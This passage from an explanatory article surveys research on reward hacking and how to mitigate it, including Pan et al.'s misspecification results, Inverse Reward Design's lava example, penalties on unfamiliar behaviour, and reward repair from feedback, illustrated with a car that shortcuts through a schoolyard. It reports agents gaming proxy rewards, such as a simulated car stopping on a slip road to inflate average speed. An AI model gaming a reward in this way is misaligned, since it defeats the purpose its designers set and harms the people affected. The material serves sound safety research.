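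Combining a better reward with a larger model can also reduce reward hacking, but does not necessarily eliminate it. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested models on questions about images and found the lowest rate of reward hacking, 11.9%, with the better of two rewards and a 32-billion-parameter model.

These findings complicate an earlier, more pessimistic result. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) altered the true rewards for four simulated tasks in nine ways. Some alterations gave an objective too little weight. Others measured a substitute for the objective, such as average speed instead of commute time, or measured the objective in only part of the environment. Pan and colleagues then trained neural networks of different sizes, the largest 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest, depending on the task.

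In five of the nine cases, training on the altered reward led to a low true reward. In four of those, behaviour changed suddenly once the network was large enough. For example, a small network controlling a car on a motorway slip road merged the car into traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. A larger network stopped the car on the slip road. Average speed rose because the many cars on the motorway no longer had to slow down, but the average commute grew longer because the car on the slip road was stuck.

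Most of the altered rewards correlated positively with the true reward over 30 sample trajectories, even when reward hacking occurred. The slip-road reward was an exception, so a test on those trajectories might have exposed it. But Laidlaw and colleagues, who used the same kind of traffic simulator, found that higher speeds were associated with shorter commutes when the cars followed a model of human driving, so a designer who tested the reward only on ordinary driving would have seen nothing wrong.

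### Treating the written reward as evidence

If a designer can't foresee every situation, the agent could at least be careful in unfamiliar ones. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to do this. In its example, a designer, Alice, writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. Because her test maps have no lava, she never thinks to penalise it, and the robot drives straight through lava when it later meets some.

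Inverse reward design, on which Ratner and colleagues built their method, treats Alice's reward as evidence of what she wants. Her maps had no lava, so rewards that punish, ignore or favour lava would all have led to equally good behaviour on them and explain her choice equally well. The robot therefore has no reason to trust the zero that Alice's reward gives to lava.

The agent then has to choose a route without knowing which reward is right. Suppose it loses 1 point for each step. The direct route takes six steps and crosses two squares of lava, while a detour takes ten steps and avoids the lava.

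| Points for each lava square | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −26 | −10 |
| 0 | −6 | −10 |
| 10 | 14 | −10 |
| Average | −6 | −10 |
| Worst case | −26 | −10 |

A robot that maximises the average return still drives through the lava, because the possibilities that lava is good and that it is bad cancel out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot take the detour, because that route has the best worst case.

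This rule depends on what the robot treats as normal. If it fixed the value of the direct route and expressed its uncertainty as a reward for avoiding lava, the detour would become the risky option. In the researchers' tests, measuring each option against what the robot would have encountered on the training maps worked best.

The method reduced the number of simulated robots that entered lava, even when they had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. It worked less well when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the robot could then mistake lava for the target. The car has the same problem with the schoolyard. If it evaluates a trip only by minutes, dollars and hard brakes, F looks like a very good ordinary trip, and the car has no reason to be cautious. It needs other information, such as the type of ground on its map, to recognise that F is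 unfamiliar.

Caution can also be a drawback, because a robot that avoids unfamiliar things would avoid a pot of gold as well as lava. The method has to solve many planning problems, and the 2017 version assumes that the reward is linear and that the designer's mistakes follow a simple pattern. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested it only in simulation, without human designers.

Later work relaxes some of these limits. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows any family of true rewards for which software can estimate the probabilities. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* lists several ways to choose a cautious policy, including taking the worst case for each state or for a whole trajectory.

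Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalise the agent for encountering different situations from the base policy. This can catch more than comparing actions, because turning into the schoolyard takes only one unusual action, but every situation after it is unfamiliar. In all their environments, this penalty led to better results on the true reward than the usual penalty on actions.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the agent against the worst reward whose correlation with the written one, under a reference policy, is a chosen value, r. Their penalty for unfamiliar behaviour has a strength of √(1 − r²)/r, which is about 0.5 when r is 0.9 and 1.7 when r is 0.5. Their method had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' in five environments. But somebody has to choose r without seeing the true reward, and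 a nurse would have little basis for preferring 0.9 to 0.5.

### Adding the trained agent's trips to the test

A simpler method is available before anyone uses the agent. The designer can train it in a simulator and show a non-expert some of the trips it now makes. The non-expert adds those trips to the ranking, and the designer tests the reward again.

Once the passenger sees F on a map and ranks it last, TAC falls from 1 to 0, because the reward still ranks the three original pairs as the passenger does but gets all three pairs with F wrong. The designer then adds a feature for driving on ground closed to cars.

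The new feature needs a weight above 29 to put F below C. A weight of 30 would pass the test, but the car would still cross the schoolyard to save more than 30 minutes, for example if a traffic jam added 45 minutes to the other trips. The designer should include a trip with a jam in the next test or prevent the car from entering the schoolyard. The car then needs retraining and another check, since it may find a different shortcut.

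The best evidence for this kind of loop comes from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025). Their method starts with a flawed written reward and trains an agent on it. It then collects comparisons between that agent's trajectories and those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human drivers. Software learns a correction from these comparisons, which mainly lowers the reward for behaviour the written reward overvalued, and the process repeats.

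The researchers tried this on three of Pan and colleagues' simulated problems (traffic, a pandemic and insulin treatment) and on a small game about watering tomatoes. After two corrections, the method did much better than all the alternatives in every task except traffic, where it matched the best of them. It eventually outperformed the reference policy in all four tasks.

A similar method that compared the trained agent's trajectories only with one another, and not with those of a reference policy, did worse. The passenger should therefore see the car's new trips alongside ordinary ones. Fresh comparisons are also important. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports better summaries and chatbot answers from refitting the reward model during training, but that method only reweights old comparisons, so it couldn't reveal a schoolyard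 that none of them included.

In the reward-repair experiments, the preferences came from a formula based on the true reward, with some random errors, rather than from people. Those errors could not come from overlooking a schoolyard, as a person watching a video might. The software could also correct the reward for any step, whereas someone designing a reward function for a passenger first has to work out which feature is missing.

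Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that once another round of repair no longer changes the agent's policy, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that the answers about every relevant pair of trajectories are free of errors and that training always finds the best policy. In the insulin task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse, so a designer who trains for longer should show people the agent's new behaviour.
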